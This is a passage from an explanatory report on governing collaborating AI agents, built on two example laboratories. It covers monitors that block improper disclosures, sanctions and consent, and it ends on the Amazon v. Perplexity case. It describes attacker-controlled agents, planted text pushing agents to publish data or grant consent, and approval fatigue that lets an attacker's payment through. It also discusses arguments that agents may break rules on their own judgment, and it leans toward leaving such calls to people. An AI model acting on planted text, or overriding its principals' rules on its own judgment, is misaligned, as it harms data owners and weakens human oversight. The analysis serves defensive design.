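The last condition deals with combined leaks, because the system keeps a record of what each agent has received. It can respond to an improper transfer in two ways. In the strict mode, the roster agent never receives the fact because Northshore is on the route. In the other mode, the roster agent receives it, but a filter removes it from any message to Northshore. Maria Costa's shifts then fit her treatment, and Northshore sees only the booking.

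The test had 144 cases, each with four agents, of which one or two were working for an attacker. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge:

| Method | Improper disclosures per case | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.84 | 81.0% |
| Judge only the release from memory, with the recipient's history | 10.47 | 83.3% |
| Judge every transfer as it happens | 6.11 | 80.7% |
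| Judge the whole route, then filter | 1.49 | 80.0% |
| Judge the whole route, strict mode | 0.62 | 77.9% |

Compared with no protection, the strict mode prevented 96% of improper disclosures and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Most of its advantage over judging transfers one by one came from stopping facts that would have spread beyond their first recipient. This is a little surprising, since a perfect judge would also have stopped those transfers. Early checks probably help because a fact that never enters the workflow can't reach a later judge in altered wording.

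How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the judging, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 68.4% with the filter and to 62.2% in the strict mode. The judge also used an average of 133,000 to 145,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) in the main test, which is a lot for a task with five multiple-choice questions.

The method assumes that the plan stays fixed and that every message passes through a monitored channel. Agents that change their plans as they work would need a new check after each change. For the two laboratories, someone would also have to know both sides' plans and what each agent had already received. Eastbay could run the check alone for its own agents, but it could trace the data only as far as Northshore.

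### What the owner can't control

Hardware can extend Eastbay's control somewhat. If Northshore processes the records inside a system like Omega, software that Eastbay has checked could count queries, block exports and delete the file on day 30. But the software can't stop a researcher from photographing a record shown on the screen.

Shared data is difficult to delete even when the recipient is willing to delete it. An agent may have copied parts of the records into its memory, mixed them with other data or drawn a conclusion from them. Lahjouji and Colaco found no existing control that meets the duty to delete or revoke what an agent has already written to memory.

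Eastbay also can't know everything that Northshore has learned elsewhere. If Northshore already has an old staff list, the directory agent's refusal to name the owner of badge 214 doesn't protect that person. Software can record what it has disclosed, but not what the recipient got from other sources.

*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on this knowledge, though only for statistics. It adds random noise so that a result barely changes when any one record is added or removed. Privacy losses from several results add up in a known way, so an owner can limit the total. Lahjouji and Colaco consider tracking this total across a long agent session an open problem. Noisy results would also be unhelpful to a safety officer who needs to know whether a particular person may board a boat.

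An owner can often protect data best by sending an answer instead. If Northshore wants a safe route across the bay, Eastbay's agent can calculate one from its twenty years of records and return ten positions. Northshore then has to trust the calculation, and enough answers could reveal much of the records. But Eastbay keeps the files and can stop answering. If Northshore needs the records themselves, Eastbay has to rely on Northshore's promise and on sanctions for breaking it.

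## Should breaking a rule be made impossible, or allowed and sanctioned?

The laboratories can protect a rule in two ways. *Regimentation* makes violations technically impossible, as when the glider rejects every command from an agent without permission to steer. *Regulation* leaves violations possible, but the parties detect and respond to them.

Singh illustrates the difference with two vending machines. A coffee machine in Vienna brews coffee only after someone inserts a coin. A cigarette machine in Valencia is so tall that short people have trouble reaching it. The height presumably discourages children, but a tall child can still use the machine, and an adult can buy cigarettes for a child.

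### The case for regimentation

Regimentation prevents harm, whereas a sanction comes after it. If an agent reveals Maria Costa's diagnosis to a stranger, a fine won't make it secret again. Agents also work so fast that one could send hundreds of messages before anyone at Northshore reads the first complaint.

Regimentation also works the same way whether an agent misread a rule, was fooled by planted text, or is acting for a principal willing to pay the fine. When FORGE stopped the unauthorized queries in the drug-label test, nobody had to investigate them or decide on a punishment.

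*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) recounts two ways to regiment agents: intercepting their messages and controlling their internal states. Controlling internal states would require Northshore to have a say in how Eastbay builds its agents, and it is unreliable with language models, which don't always follow their instructions. In practice, regimentation therefore means interception, which works only where a monitor can block the action.

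### The case for regulation

Suppose a researcher at Eastbay discovers a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of the bay. The survey's rules forbid her to publish results on her own, but she reports the bloom to the press. In Singh's version of this case, the organization excuses her because breaking the ban was necessary to protect public health and safety. The ban stays in force, and only the policy for applying sanctions changes.

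If software had blocked publication until Northshore agreed, the warning would have been delayed. Singh calls such violations "desirable deviations" and argues that norms should leave room for them without losing their force.

A supporter of regimentation could reply that the laboratories should write the exception into the rule. That works for dangers they have thought of, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular bloom is dangerous enough. The laboratories could also add an override that lets a researcher publish after giving a reason and immediately alerts Northshore. This is sensible, but it is regulation, because the software permits the violation and people judge it later.

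Regulation also covers what Eastbay does on its own website, where Northshore has no monitor, and it leaves Eastbay in control of its own computers. But some harm will happen before anyone can respond. If the researcher is wrong about the bloom, her report could close beaches and fisheries for days.

### Permission inside, prohibition outside

Singh combines the two approaches in a design pattern. Inside the organization's systems, software enforces authorizations, so nobody can act without one. Outside those systems the organization relies on prohibitions, each of which needs a sanction:

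| Act | Where it happens | Rule | What happens without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbay steers the glider | Inside | Authorization | The glider rejects the command |
| Northshore queries the current records on Eastbay's server | Inside | Authorization | The server refuses |
| Eastbay publishes joint results on its own website | Outside | Prohibition | The survey demands a public retraction or expels Eastbay |
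| Eastbay changes the software of a borrowed glider | Outside | Prohibition | Eastbay has to replace the glider |

The last act counts as outside because Eastbay has physical control of the glider at the time.

The pattern is easy to apply because it follows what the organization can control, but emergencies also happen inside the system. Suppose Eastbay's permission to steer ends at nine, and at five past nine its pilot sees the glider drifting toward a ferry. The software would reject the command that could prevent a collision. The laboratories should therefore also consider how much damage a violation could do, whether they could undo it, and how likely someone is to have a good reason for breaking the rule.

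Singh also gives each agent a filter that, by default, blocks actions that would violate a prohibition. With that setting, the researcher's agent would not send her report, and she would have to contact the press herself. This may be a good arrangement because it stops the agent from publishing by mistake but still lets a person decide whether to make an exception.

### Can the other party see a violation?

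Regulation fails if nobody notices violations, so it depends on what Nicol and colleagues call "vividness". The publication ban is fairly vivid when Eastbay puts an article on its website, but not when it emails the same results to an oil company.

A norm is *monitorable* if the parties receive enough information to determine whether somebody has violated it. Singh lists a 2015 result showing that this property can fail when systems are combined, even if each system is monitorable by itself. One way this could happen is:

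```
joint survey:      both laboratories see whether Northshore
                   has agreed to a release
funding contract:  Eastbay and its funder see what Eastbay delivers

combined rule:     Eastbay may not deliver joint results to its funder
                   unless Northshore has agreed
```

Northshore can't see the delivery, and the funder can't see whether Northshore has agreed. Only Eastbay, the party Northshore wants to check, sees both. The funder could send Northshore a receipt for every delivery, but the receipts might reveal confidential work unrelated to the survey.

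Software can sometimes infer an action that nobody observed. If the glider was at the pier at noon and five miles out at two, somebody probably moved it, even if the log contains no command. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) found that reconstructing unobserved actions significantly increased the number of violations its monitor detected. Such inferences are weaker grounds for a penalty than direct observation, because a current could also have carried the glider.

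Monitoring also costs money, and Criado (2018) points out in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* that research on norms often ignores this. Northshore could afford to search new publications once a week, but probably not to have someone read every message between the two laboratories' agents.

### From a violation to a sanction

Nardin and colleagues divide the response to a violation among five functions. If Eastbay published joint results without permission, they could work like this:

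1. The *detector* finds the article and determines that it violates the ban.
2. The *evaluator* decides whether to respond and how, considering the cause, the seriousness and Eastbay's history.
3. The *executor* carries out the sanction, for example by suspending Eastbay's bookings.
4. The *controller* records the sanction and observes whether Eastbay's conduct improves.
5. The *legislator* changes norms or sanctions that aren't working.

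One party can perform several functions, or the members can share them. The process uses two records, one of the official norms and sanctions and one of what the parties have done. Comparing them would show, for example, that the rules call for expulsion but the survey has only ever sent warnings.

The evaluator can excuse the algae researcher, but this discretion can also produce inconsistent results. In an example from Nardin and colleagues, three neighbors sell solar power together and miss out on a higher price because one of them, Mary, neglected to have her panel serviced. John overlooks the mistake because he has had good experiences with her, while Joseph tells others that she is unreliable. Such differences are normal between neighbors, but two laboratories that want similar cases treated alike would need a joint evaluator.

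The word "sanction" covers rewards as well as penalties here. Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance or enablement | Suspending Eastbay's bookings for 30 days (incapacitation) |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | A fine from the survey, or criticism from a colleague |
| Locus | Directed at others or at oneself | Northshore demands compensation, or lowers its own trust in Eastbay |
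| Mode | Direct or indirect | A fine, or a warning to other laboratories about Eastbay |
| Polarity | Positive or negative | More glider hours, or fewer |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | A written complaint, or quietly choosing another partner |

*Guidance* shows the violator how to comply, and *enablement* provides the means to do so. *Incapacitation* makes further violations impossible for a limited time, so it is a temporary form of regimentation.

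Discernability matters especially for software. If Northshore's agent starts refusing bookings without explanation, Eastbay's agent can't connect the refusals to last week's leak, so it has no reason to change its behavior. A refusal that names the violated rule is more useful.

Nardin and colleagues base their classification of sanctions on research in law, sociology, psychology and computing, and apply it to an electricity-trading scenario. The scenario shows that the categories fit many sanctions, but it doesn't show which sanctions work best.

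### When may an agent break a rule?

The algae researcher is a person. Amika Singh and Munindar Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, ask when an agent may legitimately depart from a norm. They consider several possible reasons: to protect the interests of the person it serves, to act on that person's values, to serve the public, or to protest against the norm itself. To judge whether a reason is good enough, they adapt three "validity claims" from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas:

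- *Objective*: are the facts behind the decision true?
- *Subjective*: did the agent act on a sincere belief and intention?
- *Practical*: was the decision justified in the circumstances?

In principle, all three should hold. Here is how they could apply to four versions of the algae case:

| What happened | Objective | Subjective | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bloom is toxic, Northshore doesn't answer, and the researcher reports the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
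| A faulty sensor caused an alarming reading that the researcher believed | No | Yes | Depends on whether she had time to check |
| The bloom is toxic, but the researcher publishes the entire dataset to get the credit | Yes | No | No, since a short warning would have been enough |
| Planted text convinces an agent that there is a bloom, and it publishes the data | No | Yes, if an agent can have beliefs | No, since it could have asked a person |

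The survey could excuse the researcher in the first case, and give her a lighter sanction in the second than in the third.

Singh and Singh support their account with court cases. In a 1908 case, a man tied his boat to a stranger's dock during a storm, and the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the trespass. In a case closer to the algae bloom, a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. Nobody had warned her or her parents, and California's highest court let the parents sue, reasoning that confidentiality had to give way to the danger.

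Some of the legal evidence is weaker. In the Masterpiece Cakeshop case of 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled in favor of a baker who had refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple, on the narrow ground that the state commission had shown hostility to his religion. Singh and Singh nevertheless cite the case as showing that the baker's religious values didn't justify his refusal.

The main objection to giving agents this discretion is that it invites abuse. Eastbay's agent could find a public interest in almost any publication, and a language model can write a persuasive justification in seconds. Attackers could also invent emergencies. Singh and Singh give an example of a possible reason for breaking a rule: a self-driving car turns off its headlights at night to protect its passenger from nosy neighbors. This would probably fail the practical test, but the car would apply the test itself,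 before anybody could object. Companies can also build rule-breaking into their products. Tesla's "assertive" mode let its cars roll through stop signs, which led to a safety recall in 2022.

Singh and Singh do set limits. For instance, a bank employee can't justify breaking a lending rule to earn a bonus. Others can also challenge an agent's reasons by asking about each of the three claims. Singh and Singh also suggest asking a person to decide difficult cases, which for the laboratories is probably the best answer to the objection. The agent can report the bloom to a researcher within seconds, and the researcher, who unlike the agent has a job and a reputation to lose, can decide whether to break the ban.

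### Do sanctions change what agents do?

Several experiments have tested language models in *public goods games*, which economists use to study cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into its group's pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members:

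```
payoff = 20 - own contribution + 1.6 × total contributions / group size
```

In a group of seven, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, so it does best by contributing nothing, even though the group as a whole would do best if every agent contributed everything.

At the start of each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, they had another 20 tokens to spend after seeing the contributions. Spending one token either gave another member one token or took three away. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and their labels changed every round. The table compares some of the results with those of a 2006 experiment with people:

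| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

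People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cooperate less than ordinary ones. The two o-series models in the table are reasoning models. One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing maximized its own payoff in a group without sanctions.

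The experiment doesn't show how much the sanctions affected contributions, because the agents chose their own groups. Joining the group with sanctions wasn't enough to produce high contributions, because agents on o3-mini always joined it but contributed less than those on GPT-4o-mini, which joined it much less often. All the models tested are also old now.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) examined whether Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters adjust their play during such a game. Groups of four played ten rounds. People's contributions usually fall as the game goes on, but the models' stayed level or rose.

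Teo concludes that these models choose a level of cooperation to suit the type of game and then keep to it, whatever the other players do. They didn't even contribute less in the last round, when the other players could no longer respond. A threat of future penalties would probably have little effect on such an agent. Other models may behave differently. Teo cites a benchmark in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the last round.

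*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers, elections and punishments that researchers can make more or less transparent. This makes it closer to an organization like the joint survey, but none of the three experiments includes penalties for principals.

### Penalties for agents and for principals

When an agent loses a token in a game, a number in its prompt changes. That number may influence what the model writes next, but it doesn't change the model. Unless somebody saves the result in memory or uses it for training, the loss won't affect how the agent approaches its next task.

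Singh treats an agent as a stand-in for its principal. Other parties can't control the agent, but its principal can. A sanction on Eastbay could therefore affect its agents even if they don't respond to penalties at all, because Eastbay can replace the model, rewrite the instructions or install a stricter monitor. After a leak, Northshore has several possible responses:

| Response | Falls on | What it takes to prevent another leak |
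|---|---|---|
| Put a low rating in the agent's prompt | The agent | The model has to give weight to the rating |
| Explain which rule the agent broke | The agent | The model has to follow the explanation |
| Revoke the agent's access | The agent | Eastbay must not give the same faulty agent a new key |
| Reduce Eastbay's glider hours | Eastbay | Eastbay has to care about the hours and correct its agent |

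The second response has some experimental support. In the drug-label test, FORGE's explanations were enough to get the agents to register, so those agents needed information more than a motive to comply.

Revoking access works quickly and doesn't depend on the model's preferences, but Eastbay can start a new agent with a new key in seconds. Northshore therefore has to record violations under Eastbay's name as well as the agent's. Otherwise, each new agent would begin with a clean record, and Eastbay would have little reason to fix the fault.

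Penalties on principals also have weaknesses. Eastbay may decide that a valuable discovery is worth the lost hours, and it may need days to correct an agent that can send dozens of requests in an hour. After a leak, Northshore would do best to suspend the agent's access immediately and then bring a complaint against Eastbay. Northshore could restore access only after Eastbay shows what it has changed, which would give Eastbay a reason to act quickly.

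## What does consent add to permission?

Northshore can sanction Eastbay only for breaking a norm. If the party that the norm protects has consented to the act, there is usually nothing to sanction. Singh (2022) notes in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that consent is the difference between borrowing and stealing. A borrower and a thief may both start a car with the owner's key, so having a working key doesn't show that the owner consented.

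Access control has the same limitation. Suppose Eastbay's personnel agent sends the oceanographer Maria Costa a form called "Boarding approval", and she taps "Agree" because she wants to get on Northshore's boat. The form's seventh paragraph allows Eastbay to send Northshore her whole medical file. The system issues a token, and the server that holds the file releases it after checking that the token has a genuine signature, covers the file, and hasn't expired. The release was technically permitted, but Costa never knowingly agreed to it.

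Conversely, she might gladly let Northshore see her fitness certificate, but the server might refuse access because nobody has updated its rules.

### Is consent a thought or an act?

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) describes three philosophical views of consent. On the *attitudinalist* view, consent is a state of mind. On the *communicationist* view, it is an observable act, such as saying yes. The *hybrid* view requires both.

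If a traveler decides to abandon her suitcase at an airport but tells nobody, and a stranger then takes it, the attitudinalist can say that she had consented, while the communicationist will say that she hadn't. As Singh points out, the first view doesn't explain how a private thought can give somebody else a right, and the second doesn't explain what to do about mistakes. Maria Costa, for example, tapped "Agree" but thought she was agreeing to something else.

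Singh also reports the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between doing *wrong*, which is acting without the other person's real consent, and being *culpable*, which is acting without believing that the other person has consented. If Northshore's safety officer opens the medical file in the honest belief that Maria Costa agreed, he wrongs her but isn't culpable. The stranger with the suitcase may be culpable without having wronged anybody.

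Apeiron and colleagues adopt the hybrid view, partly because it prevents unannounced changes of mind from altering consent. If a person gives consent by an observable act, only another observable act can change or withdraw it, so both sides know whether it still holds. Consent also lasts while nobody is thinking about it, so a parent who lets a child take the car is still consenting while asleep.

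### What makes consent valid?

Singh lists nine criteria and groups them under Habermas's objective, subjective and practical claims, which Singh and Singh later used to judge broken norms. Each could fail in Maria Costa's case:

| Group | Criterion | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | The agent treats her silence as a yes |
| Objective | Free will | Somebody threatens her |
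| Subjective | Truth | She thinks only the safety officer will see the file, but the press office will too |
| Subjective | Capacity | She is still sedated after treatment |
| Subjective | Cognition | She means to confirm her place on the boat and doesn't intend to release anything |
| Subjective | Attention | She taps the button without reading |
| Practical | Statutes | The law doesn't allow this kind of consent |
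| Practical | Power | Eastbay employs her, and she doesn't dare refuse |
| Practical | Honesty | Eastbay says it will delete the file in a week, but plans to keep it |

Software can check whether she gave a visible answer, and it can apply some legal rules, such as a minimum age. It can't observe most of the rest, such as whether she understood the form, and an access log may contain the same entry either way.

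The criteria are also demanding if read literally. Singh's list requires the person's beliefs to be "true and complete", but nobody knows everything about a decision. Singh's explanation is more workable because it requires the beliefs to include only the relevant facts. Somebody still has to decide which facts those are. For example, where her file goes is surely relevant, but the brand of the server that stores it probably isn't.

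### A formal model of consent

Releasing a party from a norm, as in Singh's earlier model, simply ends it. Apeiron and colleagues define consent more narrowly, as an act that removes the consequences of infringing a norm that protects somebody, for a particular purpose and under particular conditions. They set four requirements:

- The giver has to perform some act, since a thought isn't enough.
- The consent covers only one combination of receiver, action, goal and norms. If a shop's software infers from a customer's browsing that she is pregnant and starts recommending baby clothes, it has gone beyond what she agreed to.
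- The receiver must be able to do what the consent allows. An owner who lends a friend a motorcycle that the owner knows is broken hasn't met this requirement.
- The consent lasts until something happens to change or end it.

They then represent each consent as five items:

```
(giver, receiver, norms, stated goal, action)
```

The norms usually include at least one authorization from the giver and one commitment from the receiver, though a giver who offers consent without being asked doesn't need a commitment in return. The parties can add other norms. For example, someone who lends a car for a move could forbid the borrower to park it on a certain street.

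An agent that plans to act first looks up who owns the resource it would use. If the owner is somebody else and hasn't yet authorized the act, the agent states its goal and starts a negotiation. From then on, the consent is always in one of seven states, shown here with the paper's example of Facebook scanning a user's photo to suggest who is in it:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties haven't settled the terms | Facebook asks to scan the photo |
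| Deferred | They failed to agree | Facebook insists on collecting biometric data and the user refuses |
| Active | They have agreed, and the norms are in force | The user allows scanning to suggest a tag |
| Unrealised | The consent expired before the receiver used it | The user deletes the account before the scan |
| Renegotiate | One party withdrew | The user changes the settings before the scan |
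| Honoured | The parties have fulfilled all the norms | Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag |
| Violated | Somebody has broken at least one norm | Facebook scans the photo but suggests nothing |

A consent ends in every state except "negotiating" and "active". Either party can withdraw, so Facebook could also back out.

### Where consent failed in Facebook's photo tagging

The example comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Facebook's first version of Tag Suggestions allegedly stored biometric data from people's photos without their consent, which violated an Illinois privacy law. In the model, standing prohibitions protect the user's photo and account, and the consent changes only what it mentions:

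```
giver        the user
receiver     Facebook
norms        authorization: Facebook may scan the photo once the
               user has uploaded it, until the account is deleted
             commitment: if Facebook scans the photo,
               it will suggest a tag
stated goal  suggest a tag
action       scan the photo
```

The steps can now be checked one at a time:

| Step | Did it need the user's consent? | Did the consent cover it? |
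|---|---|---|
| The user uploads the photo | No, the photo is the user's own | – |
| Facebook scans the photo | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook suggests a tag | No, not in this model | Yes, Facebook had committed to it |
| Facebook stores biometric data from the photo | Yes | No |

The user's consent isn't enough to permit the last step, storing the biometric data, because storage was banned before the user agreed to anything and no authorization lifted the ban. Permission to scan a face doesn't include permission to keep a record of it, even though the same computer can do both.

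The model identifies the failure clearly, but the paper's monitoring procedure could miss it. The procedure checks only the norms inside the consent, here the authorization and the commitment. If Facebook scanned the photo, suggested a tag and also stored the biometric data, both norms would be satisfied and the procedure would mark the consent as honoured. To catch this, the monitor also has to check the standing prohibitions, or the parties have to write the ban on storage into the consent, which the model allows.

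The commitment also needs a deadline, like those in Singh's pear example. Without one, it counts as violated whenever Facebook has scanned the photo but not yet suggested a tag. A monitor that checked between the two steps would record a violation, and the consent could never leave the violated state.

Apeiron and colleagues also write that the model helps identify insincere consent and deception. The model allows a receiver's stated goal to differ from its real one, but the monitoring procedure never compares the two. The model also doesn't record whether the giver was threatened, misled or distracted. It describes what the parties agreed, so judging whether the agreement was valid requires something like Singh's criteria.

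The 2025 paper tested the model only on worked examples. A later master's thesis, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, ran simulations in which three types of agent shared resources. It varied how sensitive the agents were to consent, to see how this affected each type and the system as a whole. It also reports that language models can take in the consent model and reason with it. These results are evidence that programmers can build the model into agents. A study with people is needed to test whether the model's verdicts match people's own sense of when they have consented, and Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, lists such a study as future work.

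### Does joining mean agreeing to the rules?

Singh concludes that an agent must consent to its role in a system, because joining the system makes the agent subject to its norms. Political philosophers have debated a similar idea for centuries, because governments often claim to rest on the consent of the governed.

In Singh's account, John Locke argued that a society's laws bind only people who have consented, but that people consent tacitly just by living there. Hanna Pitkin objected in the 1960s that this makes consent meaningless. If everyone in a country counts as consenting, the government treats people who agree and people who don't the same way. Pitkin thought that a government's legitimacy depends instead on its moral quality, and that people may have a duty to resist a tyranny.

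The survey has an advantage over Locke's state, because a laboratory can read the rules before it joins and can stay out. Eastbay's signature is therefore real evidence that it consented to the rules it was shown. Rules added later pose a difficulty. Suppose the other members vote in the fourth month to make every laboratory hand over its old archives. If staying in the survey counted as agreement, Eastbay could refuse only by leaving, and by then it may have shared its best data and need the glider for the rest of the season.

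Requiring each consent to cover a single set of norms helps here, because changed norms then need a new consent. Asking for new consent after every small change in the booking hours would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is for members to agree at the start on a procedure for routine changes, while any rule that takes something a member brought into the survey requires that member's separate consent.

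Pitkin's objection also applies to rules that every member has signed. If the survey's rules required members to conceal a toxic algae bloom, the consent of every laboratory wouldn't make that right, because the people swimming in the bay never agreed to it.

### When may an agent consent for its principal?

An agent can easily give the outward signs of consent, such as ticking a box or signing with its key, but it's harder to say whether its principal has consented. Apeiron gives the example of a person who lets an agent send meeting invitations and pass that permission on to other agents. One of those agents then invites somebody the person doesn't want there. Apeiron leaves open whether the person has given up the right to decide who attends.

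A cautious answer is that an agent may apply a decision its principal has already made, but may not make a new one. Suppose Maria Costa has told her agent that the safety officer of any survey member may see her fitness certificate in order to decide whether she can board a boat:

| Request | What her agent should do |
|---|---|
| Northshore's safety officer asks for the certificate before a trip | Consent |
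| The same officer asks for her diagnosis | Ask her |
| Northshore's personnel office asks for the certificate to decide whether to hire her | Ask her |
| A document claims that she has already agreed to release everything | Ignore the claim |

The second and third requests go beyond what she decided. The last could be planted text, which can make an agent consent as easily as it can make an agent send an email.

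Permission to use something also differs from the power to let others use it. A delegation token that lets an agent read the medical file doesn't show that the agent may consent to Northshore reading it. Singh uses *consentability* for each participant's power to give particular kinds of consent. Eastbay could authorize its booking agent to accept a change of time but let only its director accept a new publication rule. Northshore would need to know about this limit, or it might reasonably rely on a signature that the agent had no authority to give.

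Unlike people, agents can read forty pages of terms every time. But an agent's attention can't fully replace its principal's. Maria Costa still has to understand the instructions she gives, and the agent has to ask her when the terms contain something she didn't foresee.

Some decisions need consent from several people. In one of Singh's examples, an agent needs consent from its user, Alice, and from her friends before it posts a picture of them together. Apeiron and colleagues assume every resource has only one owner, so their model can't yet represent this picture or a dataset the two laboratories made together.

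### Notices and approval prompts

The usual method of getting consent online is *notice and choice*, which Singh traces to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy. A company discloses what it will do with people's information and asks them to agree. Cookie banners and software licenses work this way. The method spread because it is easy to implement, but it does badly on Singh's criteria. People can't work out how a company will combine their data with other data, and they usually can't negotiate, so they accept the terms they are offered.

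Agents make the combination problem worse. Nobody could have given Maria Costa useful notice that three agents' answers, each harmless alone, would together reveal her dialysis.

Agents also ask for approval while they work. This is better in one respect, because a prompt can describe a particular act, such as paying a named supplier $400. But an agent that asks about every step may produce dozens of prompts a day, most of them for harmless acts. A person who has approved the last fifty without a problem has little reason to read the next one carefully. If that one contains the attacker's account number, the monitor will record an approval and let the payment through.

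Omega, OBPE and the medical rules written in Cedar all rely on a person's approval for some actions, so they share this weakness.

Fewer prompts would probably help more than longer ones. Eastbay could set limits in advance for routine bookings and ask a person only about acts that are expensive or hard to undo. The prompt should show the details an attacker would want to change, such as the recipient and the amount. The person should be able to refuse one step without losing the whole task. Eastbay could also record what the prompt displayed and how long it stayed open, since an approval after half a second is poor evidence that anyone read the prompt. Singh likewise wants methods that are explicit without being tedious.

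### Signed purchase mandates

Payments need better evidence because the buyer, the shop and the bank may later disagree about what the buyer wanted. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed records called *mandates*. In the original design, a buyer who is present approves a *cart mandate*, which lists the exact items and the price. A buyer who will be absent signs an *intent mandate*, which sets limits on the agent's purchases.

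Suppose a researcher at Eastbay signs an intent mandate for an agent to buy one salinity sensor for at most $900 by Friday. If the agent buys two sensors or pays $950, anyone with the mandate can see that the agent exceeded its instructions. The signature also makes any later change to these limits detectable.

A mandate is therefore strong evidence that Singh's visibility criterion is met. It also fits the model of Apeiron and colleagues fairly well, since it can specify who agreed to what and under which conditions. It is much weaker evidence that the subjective criteria are met. The signature shows that somebody used the researcher's key to approve this text, but not that the researcher read it or that the agent described the product honestly beforehand.

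Intent mandates also leave more room for dispute than cart mandates. If the agent buys a used sensor for $880, it has kept to every written limit, but the researcher may have assumed that the sensor would be new. A cart mandate avoids this by showing the researcher the product before the purchase, but it requires another prompt.

A shop that takes part in such a protocol has agreed to deal with agents. Many agents instead use ordinary websites, whose owners may not want them there.

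### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products in its store, and Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

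Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated October 31, accused Perplexity of intruding covertly in violation of federal and California computer-crime laws. Amazon sued in November. It argued in a public statement that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Customer Experience Dive reported Perplexity's reply that Amazon didn't believe in "your right to hire labor".

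The two companies were talking about different consents:

| What the assistant used | Whose consent it needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's browser, account details and money | The user's | Yes |
| Amazon's website and servers | Amazon's | No |

A user can let an assistant spend her money, but that doesn't show that Amazon has agreed to serve the assistant. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. Stays kept the injunction from taking effect during the appeal, according to a legal alert by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

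On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's servers. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

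The appeals court decided who had accessed the servers, so it didn't need to settle whether Perplexity had authorization. It did not decide that a user's consent replaces Amazon's. It also left open claims based on contract or other laws, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant.

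The ruling depends heavily on the route the messages took. Ropes & Gray and Cooley both warn that the result could be different if an AI company's own servers contacted the website. That distinction may make sense for a law against hacking, but it has little to do with consent. Running the browser on Perplexity's servers would not change the user's agreement or Amazon's refusal.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that unauthorized agents violate Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

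This argument relies on consent that the customer gave Amazon, probably long before Muse existed and probably without reading the conditions. That consent is weak by Singh's criteria. The message is better notice because it names the rule and appears when the customer is trying to use an agent. A customer who continues after reading it can hardly claim not to know what Amazon wants.

In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees problems with either outcome. If every website can create legal barriers through its terms, people risk liability whenever they visit a site without checking the rules. But Amazon made its refusal very clear, and the law arguably should respect that. Goldman also asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead.

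The two laboratories can avoid this dispute by asking for both consents. If a Northshore scientist lends Eastbay's agent her login, she can consent to the agent reading her notes, but not to it booking Northshore's glider. The agent should therefore identify itself to the booking service, even if her password alone would work, so that Northshore can decide whether to let it in.

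## Who is responsible when the collaboration causes harm?

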